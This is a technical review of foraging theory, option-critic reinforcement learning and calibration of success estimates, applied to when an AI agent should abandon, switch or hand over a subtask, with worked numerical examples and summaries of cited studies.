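Constantino and Daw (2015), in *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task*, asked people to choose repeatedly between harvesting a shrinking resource and switching to a fresh one. People adjusted how long they stayed with a resource when the average reward changed. Under one simple rule, a person keeps a running average of past rewards and leaves when they expect the next harvest to be worse than that average. This rule fitted people's choices better than temporal-difference learning, the dominant model of reward learning in neuroscience.

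*Chronic and Acute Stress Promote Overexploitation in Serial Decision Making* (Lenow, Constantino and colleagues, 2017) measured how close people come to the optimum in a very similar task. Its 65 participants picked apples from virtual trees. Each harvest took 3 seconds and yielded on average 88% of the one before, while moving to a new tree took 6 or 12 seconds. The best rule was to leave once the yield fell to 6.52 apples a harvest when travel was short and 5.31 when it was long. People did lower their thresholds when travel took longer, but in both settings their thresholds were about one apple too low, which means one or two extra harvests per tree. This mistake reduced earnings only slightly. On an average tree with short travel, the best plan is four harvests, and a fifth lowers earnings by less than 2%.

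*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) calls over-staying "almost ubiquitous" in such experiments and attributes it to impatience, since food in the present patch arrives sooner than food that requires travel. The same impatience accounted for the rats' choices in separate tests of waiting. Lenow and colleagues found that people under more stress stayed longer, perhaps because stress makes the alternatives seem poorer. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* suggests that animals may also be seeking things other than food, such as safety or a chance to learn about their surroundings. Misunderstanding the task is a less likely cause. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, some people over-stayed even after researchers warned them that trying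 to find every reward would hurt their results, although the gerbils didn't over-stay.

Another reply is that the theorem is the wrong standard, because it assumes knowledge that people don't have. In *Humans adapt their foraging strategies and computations to environment complexity*, Harhen and Bornstein (2022) analysed 116 people who played a game of digging for gems on rich, neutral and poor planets, without being told that the planets differed. Players over-stayed on poor and neutral planets but not on rich ones, and they over-stayed less in the last two rounds than in the first two. Harhen and Bornstein's model sorts planets into types by how quickly their yields fall, and gives less weight to the rewards of leaving while the type is uncertain. It predicted how long players stayed better than two models that didn't sort planets. Harhen and Bornstein argue in *Overharvesting in human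 patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning* that over-staying can result from rational learning of this kind.

The improvement with experience doesn't show that the early over-staying was rational, since players may have been getting better at the game. Kilpatrick and El Hady show that whether learning is a reason to stay depends on what the forager doesn't know. If it doesn't know how much food a patch starts with, staying helps. In their model, each find slows later finds by a tenth in a patch that began with ten items, but only by a fortieth in one that began with forty. The forager can therefore infer the starting amount from the widening gaps between finds, up to three times as fast as it would learn the rate of a patch that never ran down.

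If the forager doesn't know what share of patches are rich, staying longer in one patch hardly helps it find out, because each patch counts as only one observation. When 40% of patches are rich, the typical error in the estimated share is about 15 percentage points after 10 patches and 8 after 40, even if the forager identifies every patch correctly. To learn the share quickly, it should leave rich patches early. Players of the planet game were unsure about both, so a wish to learn could have made them stay longer or leave earlier. Harhen and Bornstein's explanation therefore depends on its other assumption, that people discount future rewards more when they are uncertain.

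### Artificial foragers

Fonseca and colleagues tested whether artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) follow the theorem. Their agents moved between two patches in a simple video game. Each step in a patch gave about 1% less reward than the step before, and the patches were 3 to 9 steps apart. Under the theorem, the best stay is about 23 steps when the patches are 3 steps apart and 40 when they are 9 steps apart.

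DreamerV2 learns a model of its world and plans by simulating what would happen next. Its stays were close to the optimal length, but on average too long in at least three of the four maps. PPO, which learns without such a model, stayed far longer, and longest on the map where it should have left soonest. A third agent, R2D2, didn't learn the task. Fonseca and colleagues credit DreamerV2's success to its world model. But they tested only one agent with such a model and tuned none of the three, so PPO's settings may partly explain its long stays.

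Discounting future rewards explains little of why DreamerV2 stays too long. Its training discounted rewards by 0.5% for each step of delay, which lengthens the best stay by only about one step. Fonseca and colleagues point instead to the agent's limited view of the map and the randomness in its choices.

A wrong model of the environment can also make over-staying much worse. In Kilpatrick and El Hady's simulations, a forager that slightly underestimated how fast patches ran down still did well. Once its estimate was about a quarter too low, it did worse than the best rule that used no model. It expected more food than the patch had ever held, so it could go on waiting in an empty patch. Overestimating depletion only made it leave early, and the model remained worthwhile until the estimate was almost 50% too high. Performance collapsed suddenly because these patches hold a fixed number of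 items and yield nothing once those are gone. A file also has a fixed number of bugs, so an agent that overestimates how many remain may keep looking after it has found them all.

### Searching for information and dividing effort

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card applied foraging theory to people looking for information. *Information Farming* (Azzopardi and Roegiest, 2026) summarises their theory as having three parts. Information scent consists of cues, such as titles, that suggest whether a source is worth opening. The diet model covers which kinds of source to use. The patch model applies Charnov's theorem to a website or database, which the searcher should leave when the expected gain from searching it further falls below the average available elsewhere.

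Suppose an agent's query returns four pages of results with 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 useful facts, and each page takes a minute to read. The number of pages the agent should read depends on how long it takes to set up a new query.

| Pages read | Total facts | Facts per minute, 2-minute setup | Facts per minute, 6-minute setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 1.90 | 1.06 |
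| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 1.00 |

The agent should read two pages in the first case and three in the second. Azzopardi and Roegiest argue that generative AI is changing this kind of search, because people can now use prompts to grow and refine an answer in one place. The theorem fits prompting less well, since a good prompt can make the next step more productive than the last.

For an agent with several subtasks, travel time is the time it spends reading files and recovering its place after a switch. The main difference from foraging is that the list of subtasks and the budget are both limited, so the threshold for leaving depends on the budget rather than on a long-run average. Suppose an agent has 100 minutes for two subtasks that yield $2\sqrt{t}$ and $\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ minutes, and that switching is free. It should spend 80 minutes on the first and 20 on the second, because their marginal yields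 are then equal, at about 0.11 a minute. With only 25 minutes, the split is 20 and 5, and the final marginal yield is about 0.22 a minute. If switching takes time, an agent near the end of its budget may do best to stay with a subtask that yields almost nothing, because a switch would use most of the time left.

An agent can also choose which subtask comes next and return to old ones, whereas Charnov's forager takes patches in the order it meets them. Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck (2021), in *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior*, studied people who collected rewards from a few sites that refilled at different speeds. When people could choose among the sites, they left each one at a higher yield than when they could not choose, and they earned more overall. A model that included the state of the other sites explained their decisions better than one that used only an average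 reward rate.

### Subtasks that pay only when finished

The analogy fails for subtasks that are worth nothing until they are complete. A forager that leaves a bush keeps the berries it has eaten, but a half-finished database migration may be useless. The marginal yield of such a subtask is zero until the last step, so an agent that followed the theorem's rule literally would leave immediately.

When a subtask yields its reward only on completion, the agent should compare that reward with the time still needed. Suppose a subtask yields 100 after 50 minutes of work, and the agent can get 1.5 a minute elsewhere. The subtask is worth starting because it yields an average of 2 a minute. After 30 minutes, only 20 remain, so finishing yields 5 a minute. The case for staying therefore grows stronger with time, unlike in a depleting patch, where it weakens.

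If the subtask may fail, the agent also needs to estimate its chance of success. With 20 minutes left, it gives up 30 by staying, so it should finish if that chance is above 0.3. At the start, it needed a chance above 0.75. These thresholds assume that the agent learns nothing more before the end. If it will learn more, the Bellman equation applies again, with 1.5 subtracted from the value of continuing for each minute the agent could have spent elsewhere.

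An agent could instead track a visible sign of progress, such as the number of tests passed, but this can bring back the original mistake. Nine of ten tests may pass within minutes while the tenth requires an hour of redesign. Judged by tests passed per minute, the subtask appears to yield almost nothing after the ninth. But if the user needs all ten, the agent has earned no reward yet, and the hour of redesign would earn all of it.

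## How can an agent learn when to end a subtask?

To apply the foraging rules, an agent must know what its subtask yields and what it could gain elsewhere. It can estimate both from experience by reinforcement learning. Researchers have tried to use these estimates to teach agents when to end one subtask and choose another.

### Options and interruption

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced a standard description of a subtask, called an option. (The term is unrelated to the option value of waiting.) An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a termination function $\beta(s)$, which gives the probability that it ends on reaching state $s$. For a robot opening a door, the option could start wherever there is a door, its policy would have the robot grasp and turn the knob, and $\beta$ would be 1 once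 the door was open. When one option ends, a higher-level policy chooses the next. The termination function can also depend on what has happened since the option began, which allows a time limit.

Let $Q(s,o)$ be the value of continuing option $o$ from state $s$ until it ends by itself, and $V(s)$ the value of choosing an option afresh. Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent that drops its option whenever $V(s)$ exceeds $Q(s,o)$ does at least as well from every state as one that always finishes, and strictly better from any state that can lead to an interruption. An agent that interrupts once and then finishes every later option gets $V(s)$ instead of the smaller $Q(s,o)$. The same argument then applies to each later option.

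In one of their examples, an agent crosses an open space using controllers that each lead to a landmark. The agent takes 600 steps if it reaches each landmark before switching controllers, and 474 if it can switch early and cut the corners. The best possible route takes 425. The rule improves on full commitment but isn't always optimal, because $Q$ is calculated as if the agent will finish whatever it continues. Like Davidov and colleagues' rule for abandoning answers, this one leaves out the chance to quit later.

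### Learning the termination function

To use the interruption rule, an agent must already have the options and their values. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) shows how an agent can learn both, along with the termination functions. After each action, the agent updates its value estimates (the "critic"). It then makes actions that did well more likely and adjusts $\beta$, the probability of ending the option in the state it has just reached. It ends the option with that probability and, if it does, chooses another.

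The adjustment to $\beta$ follows from the value of arriving in a state with an option still running:

$$U(s,o) = (1-\beta)\,Q(s,o) + \beta\,V(s)$$

Raising $\beta$ changes this value at the rate $V(s) - Q(s,o)$. The negative of this rate, $A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$, is the advantage of staying. Training lowers $\beta$ where the advantage is positive and raises it where the advantage is negative. If continuing is worth 50 and choosing again is worth 52, the advantage is −2, so each increase of 0.1 in $\beta$ adds 0.2 to the expected value. The termination gradient theorem sums these effects over all states, with more weight on states the agent reaches often and soon.

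Bacon and colleagues tested the method on Four Rooms, a small grid of rooms joined by doorways. The options tended to end near the doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways mattered. When the researchers moved the goal, the agent recovered faster than agents without options.

With longer training, however, options tend to shrink until each lasts a single step. Single actions are enough to solve any problem of this kind, and the agent loses nothing by choosing again, so maximizing reward gives it no reason to keep long options. The pressure on $\beta$ is also uneven. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 9, and the agent picks the better one 95% of the time when it chooses afresh. Then $V$ is 9.95, so the better option has an advantage of only 0.05, while the worse one has −0.95. If the agent always picked the better one, no option could have a positive advantage. Harutyunyan,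 Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, also attribute the shrinking to noise in the value estimates, which can make another option look better when it isn't.

### A margin for switching

*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) counteracts this with a deliberation cost $\eta$, a penalty the agent receives each time it ends an option. Training then adjusts $\beta$ according to $A + \eta$ instead of $A$. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) describes $\eta$ as how much better another option must be to replace the current one.

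In the example with values of 50 and 52, an agent with $\eta = 1$ still learns to end the option, because −2 + 1 is negative. With $\eta = 3$, it learns to stay, because −2 + 3 is positive. Staying is right if switching means rereading files at a loss of 3, since the agent would end up with 49 instead of 50. If switching loses nothing, $\eta = 3$ keeps the agent on an option that is worse by 2.

A margin can also allow for errors in the estimates. Suppose two approaches are equally good, but the estimated difference between them has a standard deviation of 1. Without a margin, the agent would switch half of the time because the other approach looks better. With a margin of 2, it would switch only about 2% of the time.

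Harb and colleagues tested several values of $\eta$ on Atari games. Without the cost, the options soon ended at every step. In the maze game Amidar, an agent trained with the cost ended its options mainly at intersections, where it had to choose a direction.

| $\eta$ | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
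| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

*Final scores when the agent counts only the cost of the immediate switch, from Harb and colleagues.*

The best value of $\eta$ here was 0.02 in all four games, but the results were much less regular when the agent also counted the cost of later switches. In Hero, it then scored 0 with $\eta$ at 0.005 and 19,745 with $\eta$ at 0.03. Because $\eta$ is in the same units as the reward, its effect also depends on the size of a game's rewards.

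Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid the problem by using the task's reward to train options' policies but not their termination. Their Termination Critic instead trains each option to end in as predictable a state as possible. It measures unpredictability by entropy, which is 0 if an option always ends in the same state and 2 bits if it is equally likely to end in any of four. This can produce subtasks with predictable endings, which are useful for planning, but it doesn't teach an agent when to give up. An option that ends only when the tests pass has a predictable ending, but may run forever if they never pass. Harutyunyan and colleagues say that finding a general way to ensure that learned options end is an open problem.

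### Does a learned termination function help?

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, prove that a termination function trained only to maximize reward cannot improve performance when the agent uses the same values to choose options and to decide when to stop them. The current option can never be worth more than the best available option, so continuing is never strictly better than stopping and choosing again. If the agent stops on ties, it ends its option at every step and chooses again, often picking the same one. A fixed rule to choose again at every step would produce the same behaviour.

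The values used for choosing and stopping can differ if the agent explores by adding a bonus to little-tried options when choosing, while the stopping test uses the raw estimates. The test can then block exploration. In Liu and Jing's example, a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, while a bad one always gives 1/2. The agent tries each option twice, ending with the bad one. With probability 1/16, the good option gives 0 both times, so its estimated value is 0. The exploration rule would later select it again, but the stopping test compares 0.5 for staying with 0 for switching, so the agent stays with the bad option and never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate.

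In that case, the agent loses 1/4 on every later step. Its regret, the expected shortfall from always using the best option, is therefore at least $(T-2)/64$ after $T$ steps. For an agent that reconsiders at every step, Liu and Jing prove an upper limit of about $64 \ln T + 2$. After a million steps, the two bounds are about 15,600 and 890. They don't guarantee lower regret for the agent that reconsiders until about 44,000 steps, and they describe the worst case. If the current option is the best, the agent avoids some losses by not exploring.

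This doesn't contradict the interruption theorem, which assumes exact values and a fixed way of choosing options. A learning agent has neither, and its stopping decisions affect what data it collects.

Liu and Jing also compared learned termination with forced termination at every step in Four Rooms. With two options, agents with learned termination needed 12–24% fewer steps late in training. With four options there was little difference, and with eight they needed 11–37% more. This fits the theory, because more options need more exploration. In tests with neural networks, neither method was consistently better. In a version of the task where the researchers could calculate the trained agents' performance exactly, the two methods did equally well within the margin of error.

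Improvements that looked like a benefit of longer subtasks had come from having spare policies, since adding options still helped when every option lasted one step. The policies inside the options had explored so little that a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59% of states. With eight options, all eight were wrong in only 4% of states, so the agent usually had a usable one. When Liu and Jing made a single option explore during training, the agent's average journey fell from 307 steps to 55.

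An agent that can reconsider without extra time or computation should therefore do so at every step and focus its learning on improving its value estimates. This holds even if switching takes work, provided that the agent subtracts that work from the value of each alternative. A separate termination function is more useful when reconsidering takes substantial time or computation, which was Harb and colleagues' original reason for a deliberation cost. This can be true for language-model agents, since the large judges that Liang and colleagues tested often cost more than they saved.

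### A switching cost that varies by state

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace the fixed $\eta$ with a cost that the agent learns for each state and option. An agent that learned this cost by maximizing reward would set it to zero, because any positive cost lowers the total. They instead train the cost to match the gap in value between the current option and its best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. If the current option is worth 50 and the best alternative 45, the target is 5. If the alternative is worth 52, the target is 0, so the cost doesn't delay the switch, whereas a fixed cost of 3 would.

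| Switching cost | Steps to the goal | Average steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Falls the longer an option runs | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Learned from the value gap | 19.1 | 3.0 |

*Performance in Four Rooms after training, from Ammoura and colleagues.*

The agent with the longest options took by far the longest route, so persistence isn't a good goal in itself. In a simulated pinball maze, Ammoura and colleagues moved the goal after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, agents with the learned cost reached the new goal 52% of the time, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed cost and 15% for agents with a duration-based cost. These are averages over ten training runs per method, and results varied widely between runs.

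It is less clear why the method works. The target is positive only where the current option is already the best, and an agent that chose again by value would pick that option anyway. The benefit must therefore come from fewer random switches or from the cost's effect on what the agent learns. An agent that reconsidered at every step would have tested Liu and Jing's explanation, but the study did not include one, although its agent without a switching cost came close. The learned cost also depends on the value estimates, so if the agent wrongly ranks its current option first, the cost makes it even less likely to switch.

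### Learning from hindsight

Option-critic agents have to try alternatives to learn their value. If the value of stopping is already known, an agent can learn from finished episodes instead. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer, 2025) did this with 11,627 calls in which a European telecommunications company offered its customers a new electricity provider. 5.5% of the calls led to a sale, and the failed calls took up 82% of the total time.

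The average call lasted 195 seconds, and each second on the phone produced about 0.00028 sales. Manzoor and colleagues used this rate as the value of time to work out when it would have been best to quit each finished call. They should have quit failed calls at the first opportunity. Successful calls were always worth completing, because even the longest, at 3,094 seconds, used time worth only 0.87 of a sale.

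These labels depend on the outcome, which isn't known when the agent has to decide. Manzoor and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4.1 to predict the label from the transcript so far, which gives a probability that quitting would turn out to be best. The agent shouldn't always follow the likelier label. Suppose a call has a 20% chance of success and will take another 400 seconds. "Quit" will be the right label four times in five, but the agent should stay, because the call is expected to yield 0.2 of a sale and the remaining time is worth only 0.11.

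The researchers turned probabilities into decisions by choosing a quitting threshold for each checkpoint, using backward induction on separate calls. With 100 possible thresholds at each of three checkpoints, this requires 300 comparisons instead of the million needed to test every combination.

On 2,438 new calls, an agent that could quit after 60 or 90 seconds would have saved 46 of 128 hours and lost 4 of 132 sales. If salespeople spent the saved time on similar prospects, they would make an estimated 47 more sales, for a net gain of 33%. Adding a checkpoint at 30 seconds raised the time saved to 69 hours and the net gain to 37%. By the same formula, those figures imply that this agent would have lost about 20 of the original sales. The gains were calculated from recorded calls, not measured in a live trial, and they assume there are enough equally good prospects to fill the saved time.

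A version of GPT-4.1 trained to predict failure reached an AUC of 0.94 from the first 60 seconds of a call. Differences between prospects probably account for much of this accuracy, but they are useful for deciding when to quit because quitting means calling someone else.

The method works with recordings because the agent only listens. If it waits, the call goes on as it did in the recording, and if it quits, the call ends. The agent doesn't need the trial and error of reinforcement learning with rewards for quitting. But it can't learn to stay longer than the salespeople did, because the recordings don't show how the calls they abandoned might have ended.

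Finished coding runs can provide the same kind of labels when the alternative to continuing is quitting or calling a helper of known value. But finding out whether a different approach or a fresh run would have succeeded takes further runs, like those Shen and colleagues made.

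## What must success estimates be like for a stopping rule to work?

The stopping rules in the earlier sections compare an estimated chance of success with the value of some alternative. A rule that is optimal with exact probabilities can do badly with poor estimates. Estimates can be wrong in several ways, and fixing one fault often leaves the others in place.

### Estimating the right quantity

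A stopping rule needs the probability that this agent will succeed if it continues from this prefix with the budget it has left. Shen and colleagues write this as

$$V(h_t) = P(Y=1 \mid h_t,\ \pi,\ B-t)$$

where $h_t$ is the prefix after $t$ steps, $\pi$ is the agent, $B$ is the total number of steps allowed, and $Y$ is 1 if the run succeeds. The same prefix can have a value of 0.7 with 40 steps left and 0.2 with 10.

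Confidence in the latest step differs from confidence in the whole task and is usually higher. If a task takes 50 steps and each has an independent 0.98 probability of being right, the agent gets them all right only 36% of the time. Hathidara (2026) adds in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that long tasks often have many valid solutions, so it may be unclear whether a single step is correct.

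An agent's confidence in its current approach can also underestimate its overall chance of success. Suppose its current line of search has a 0.2 chance of finding the answer, and it has time for three more that are independent and equally promising. Its chance of success is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, so it shouldn't quit for a fallback worth 0.5.

Language models may confuse these two quantities. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step of difficult research questions. Confidence at the end of a run predicted the outcome well, with an average AUC of 0.85, but halfway through, no measure of uncertainty had an AUC above 0.60. On one set of web-search questions, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, and confidence before the last change had little relation to the outcome. On command-line tasks, where agents changed direction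 less often, the halfway AUC was between 0.66 and 0.78.

The agent needs comparable estimates for continuing and for each alternative. For a restart, Shen and colleagues use the share of fresh runs that succeed within the steps that remain. Suppose six of eight recorded runs succeeded, but only two did so within 40 steps. With 40 steps left, a restart has an estimated 0.25 chance of success, so an agent with a 0.4 chance if it continues should continue. Using the overall success rate of 0.75 would wrongly favor restarting. If the agent overestimates both continuing and restarting by 0.2, it still chooses correctly between them, but it may wrongly turn down a helper whose value it knows exactly.

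### Calibration near the threshold

Estimates are calibrated if, among the runs given a success probability of $p$, a fraction $p$ succeed. Miscalibration does harm only where it changes a decision. Suppose an agent should hand over when its chance of success is below 0.75. Estimating 0.95 for a run whose true chance is 0.85 does no harm, because the agent should finish the run either way. But estimating 0.80 for a run whose true chance is 0.70 makes the agent finish when it should hand over.

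Shaikh derives a limit on this loss for the choice between handing over now and finishing alone. Let $b$ be the true probability of success given the evidence so far, $\hat b$ the agent's estimate, and $L$ the loss from a wrong answer. The two choices are equally good at the threshold, and each point of probability below it makes finishing worse by $0.01L$. A wrong choice therefore loses $L$ times the distance from $b$ to the threshold. The agent chooses wrongly only if the threshold lies between $b$ and $\hat b$, so that distance can't exceed the error in the estimate. Averaging over runs gives

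$$\text{extra loss} \le L\;\mathbb{E}\,|\hat b - b|$$

In the example above, with $L = 1$, the error is 0.10 and the agent loses 0.05.

The bound holds only if the agent uses the threshold at which finishing and handing over have the same expected loss. Suppose handing over has an expected loss of 0.25, so the right threshold is 0.75, but the agent uses 0.5. If it estimates a 0.51 chance of success for a run whose true chance is 0.49, it finishes, and its expected loss is 0.26 higher than if it had handed over, although its estimate is off by only 0.02.

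Calibration matters less when the user chooses how often the agent quits instead of assigning a value to quitting. Davidov and colleagues set their cutoff to abandon a chosen share of answers, so only the ranking of the estimates mattered. Halving every estimate would have halved the cutoff without changing which answers were abandoned. They had to convert the estimates into observed success rates before comparing them with the actual value of a fallback.

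### Telling good runs from bad ones

Calibrated estimates can still be useless for deciding when to stop if they don't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 chance of success on half of its tasks and a 0.3 chance on the other half. If it estimates the average, 0.6, for every task, its estimates are calibrated. But with the same threshold of 0.75, it hands over every task, for an expected loss of 0.25 per task. With exact estimates, it would attempt the easy tasks at an expected loss of 0.10 and hand over the hard ones at 0.25, for an average of 0.175.

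Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, doesn't detect this problem. It sorts estimates into groups and averages the gap between each group's mean estimate and its success rate, so it is zero for the constant 0.6. Shaikh shows that ECE, when computed without grouping, can't exceed the mean error $\mathbb{E}|\hat b - b|$. Estimates with a high ECE are therefore poor, but those with a low ECE may be poor too.

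A better measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. In the example, exact estimates score 0.15 and the constant scores 0.24 (lower is better). The excess of 0.09 equals the average squared error in the probabilities, which gives Shaikh's second bound:

$$\text{extra loss} \le L\sqrt{\mathrm{BS}(\hat b) - \mathrm{BS}(b)}$$

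Here the bound is 0.3 and the actual extra loss is 0.075. Nobody can observe $\mathrm{BS}(b)$ for a real agent, but it depends only on the available evidence, so lowering the Brier score of the estimates also lowers the bound.

ECE and the Brier score can diverge widely, as Hathidara's results show. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on simulated household tasks and rewarded it for stating a confidence close to the eventual outcome. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, so a constant estimate of 5.7% would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained models' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, so some were hardly better than the constant.

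The training improved the model's estimates somewhat. Among the 10% of early steps where the model was most confident, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The model had learned to recognise hard tasks sooner, but not to tell which attempts at the same task would succeed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that this was difficult for monitors too. Recognising hard tasks helps an agent choose which tasks to hand over, but is less useful for choosing which runs to restart.

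Some failures look like successes. In a simulation, Shaikh gave some failing tasks the same kind of evidence as successful ones. With no such tasks, 95.2% of final answers were right. When such tasks made up 30% of the failing ones, accuracy fell to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the misleading evidence led the agent to keep some of them.

Recalibration would not have solved this problem, although Shaikh concludes that calibration matters more than the decision rule. In the simulation, 60% of tasks succeed and 12% are disguised failures. A task that looks successful therefore has a 0.60/0.72 = 0.83 chance of success, which is still above the final threshold of 0.75, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would keep these tasks. To detect the disguised failures, the agent needs different evidence, such as a test of the answer.

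### Consistency over time

If an agent expects its estimate to be lower after the next step, on average, it should lower the estimate now. Exact probabilities satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_{t+1} \mid h_t\,] = b_t$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The property holds because $b_t$ already averages over everything the next step might reveal. The estimate can still move a long way, as in the first worked example, where a diagnostic step moved it from 0.3 to either 1 or 0. But the agent can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

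Estimates can be calibrated at every step and still break this rule. Suppose half of all runs succeed, and each step independently gives a good sign 80% of the time in runs that will succeed and 20% of the time in runs that will fail. A monitor that uses only the latest sign estimates 0.8 after a good one and 0.2 after a bad one, and both estimates are calibrated. But after a good sign, the next one will be good with probability 0.68, so the monitor's estimate will fall from 0.8 to an average of 0.61 at the next step. After a good sign and then a bad one, the true chance of success is 0.5, but the monitor estimates 0.2. A harness that stops below 0.3 would abort this run despite its even chance of success. Monitors that read only the last few steps, such as StopLoss from Liang and colleagues, can have this flaw.

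Exact estimates also can't swing back and forth indefinitely. *From Drift to Coherence*, a paper on language models' beliefs, notes that the martingale property guarantees beliefs will settle towards a limit. If an estimate starts at 0.5, its squared changes add up to at most 0.25 on average, enough for 25 moves of 0.1. A monitor that keeps jumping between 0.2 and 0.8 is overreacting to new evidence.

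He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the belief a language model expresses at the start of its reasoning predicts how that belief will change by the end. They fitted a line relating the change to the initial belief, using forecasts, disputed opinions and decisions about academic papers. The slope should be zero, but it was often positive, which means that models tended to become more convinced of whatever they had believed at the start. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 rises by 0.06 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.2. On questions with known answers, larger slopes went with worse Brier scores.

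A drift that is the same for every estimate doesn't change the slope. In Li and colleagues' research tasks, average confidence fell from 77% halfway through a run to 65% at the end, while only 31% of runs succeeded. (Even exact estimates could drift between these two points, because the halfway point is known only after the run ends, but their final average would match the success rate.) Subtracting 12 points from the halfway estimates would make average confidence consistent between the two points but still leave it 34 points too high.

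The martingale property applies to all runs taken together. Among runs that eventually fail, even exact estimates must fall to zero by the end, so a downward drift in a sample of failed runs is not evidence that the estimates are wrong.

### How fast the agent will learn

An agent can choose between finishing and handing over using only its current estimate, but to decide whether to take another step before choosing, it must also know how far that estimate is likely to move. In the earlier handover example, an agent with an estimate of 0.7 should take its last step because it will move the estimate to 0.9 or 0.5. If the step would move the estimate only to 0.72 or 0.68, the agent would hand over either way, so it should hand over now and save the step.

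When the evidence from each step is independent, Shaikh measures the speed of learning by the Chernoff information:

$$C = -\ln \min_{0\le s\le 1} \sum_k f_0(k)^s f_1(k)^{1-s}$$

Here $f_1(k)$ and $f_0(k)$ are the probabilities of observing $k$ at one step in runs that will succeed and in runs that will fail. After $t$ steps, the chance that an exact estimate is on the wrong side of a given threshold is at most a constant times $e^{-Ct}$. If 30% of steps fail in runs that will succeed and 60% in runs that will fail, as in the example of Wald's test, $C$ is about 0.048, and the bound falls tenfold every 48 steps. If the 30% were 10% instead, the bound would fall tenfold every 14 steps.

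An agent that treats correlated steps as independent becomes too confident, but in Shaikh's simulations this raised the total cost per task only from 0.153 to 0.158. Real evidence can also arrive unevenly. In Shaikh's test with coding models, from about 25% to 55% of the way through, the latest words no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and for a while they were misleading. Shaikh therefore suggests measuring how estimates changed in recorded runs and using those changes in the backward induction.

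### Stopping removes its own evidence

When a harness aborts a run, nobody finds out whether the run would have succeeded. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs show an early error, that 40% of these would succeed if they continued, and that 80% of the other runs succeed. A monitor wrongly estimates that runs with early errors have a 10% chance of success, so the harness aborts them all. The log then contains no evidence that the estimate is too low. It shows an 80% success rate for the completed runs, although 60% of all 100 runs would have succeeded if none had been aborted. If the developers record aborted runs as failures, runs with early errors will appear never to succeed.

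*EarlyEval* (2026) describes a system that deliberately makes a similar substitution to reduce the cost of benchmarks. When its predictor stops a run early, the system records the prediction as the run's score. Anyone who later trained a predictor on those scores would be training it partly on earlier predictions.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects lenders, who see repayments only on loans they grant. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining on accepted cases can lead as far from the right model as possible. In the paper's example, every case has a good outcome, and 10% of cases have a certain feature. The model can ignore the feature or count it in a case's favour. When all outcomes are available, the best model ignores it. But if the model starts by accepting only cases with the feature,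 it is retrained only on those cases, all with good outcomes, and gives the feature the greatest possible weight.

Davidov et al. and Liang et al. avoided this problem by training their monitors on completed runs. The problem returns when the agent or its tasks change, because developers then need new outcomes from the kinds of runs that the monitor now stops before they finish.

One remedy is to let a random share of flagged runs continue. If the harness continues 10% of them, each can count as ten in later training. Suppose it flags 500 runs and continues 50, of which 20 succeed. The estimated success rate of flagged runs is then 40%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Without such a sample, reweighting can't help, because the log contains no finished runs of that kind. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of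 expert consistency*, likewise warn that standard corrections for biased samples often fail in this setting. Runs near the threshold are the best ones to continue, because stopping and continuing are almost equally good there and little is lost. Their outcomes also show whether the estimates are calibrated where small errors can change the decision.

How long an agent should keep sampling depends on how much it values later rewards. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studies a simple version of this problem in which every case has the same unknown chance of success. If later rewards count for less, the best policy starts with a lenient cutoff, because early outcomes can inform many later decisions, and then becomes stricter. It may eventually reject every case and stop learning. If only the long-run average reward matters, the best policy keeps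 accepting some cases indefinitely.

A harness that saves the files and conversation of an aborted run can also finish the run later, which shows what would have happened. Reconstructing a run from its log is less reliable. When Shen and colleagues repeated the recorded commands, they reproduced only 70 of 94 runs exactly.

If the missing outcomes can't be recovered, developers can use a range for the share of aborted runs that would have succeeded. In the example of 100 runs, if that share is between 20% and 50%, the overall success rate is between 50% and 65%. Valdrighi and colleagues train their model against the worst case within such a range. They prove that each retraining then stays within a limited distance of the result with complete data, and that a narrower range reduces this distance.

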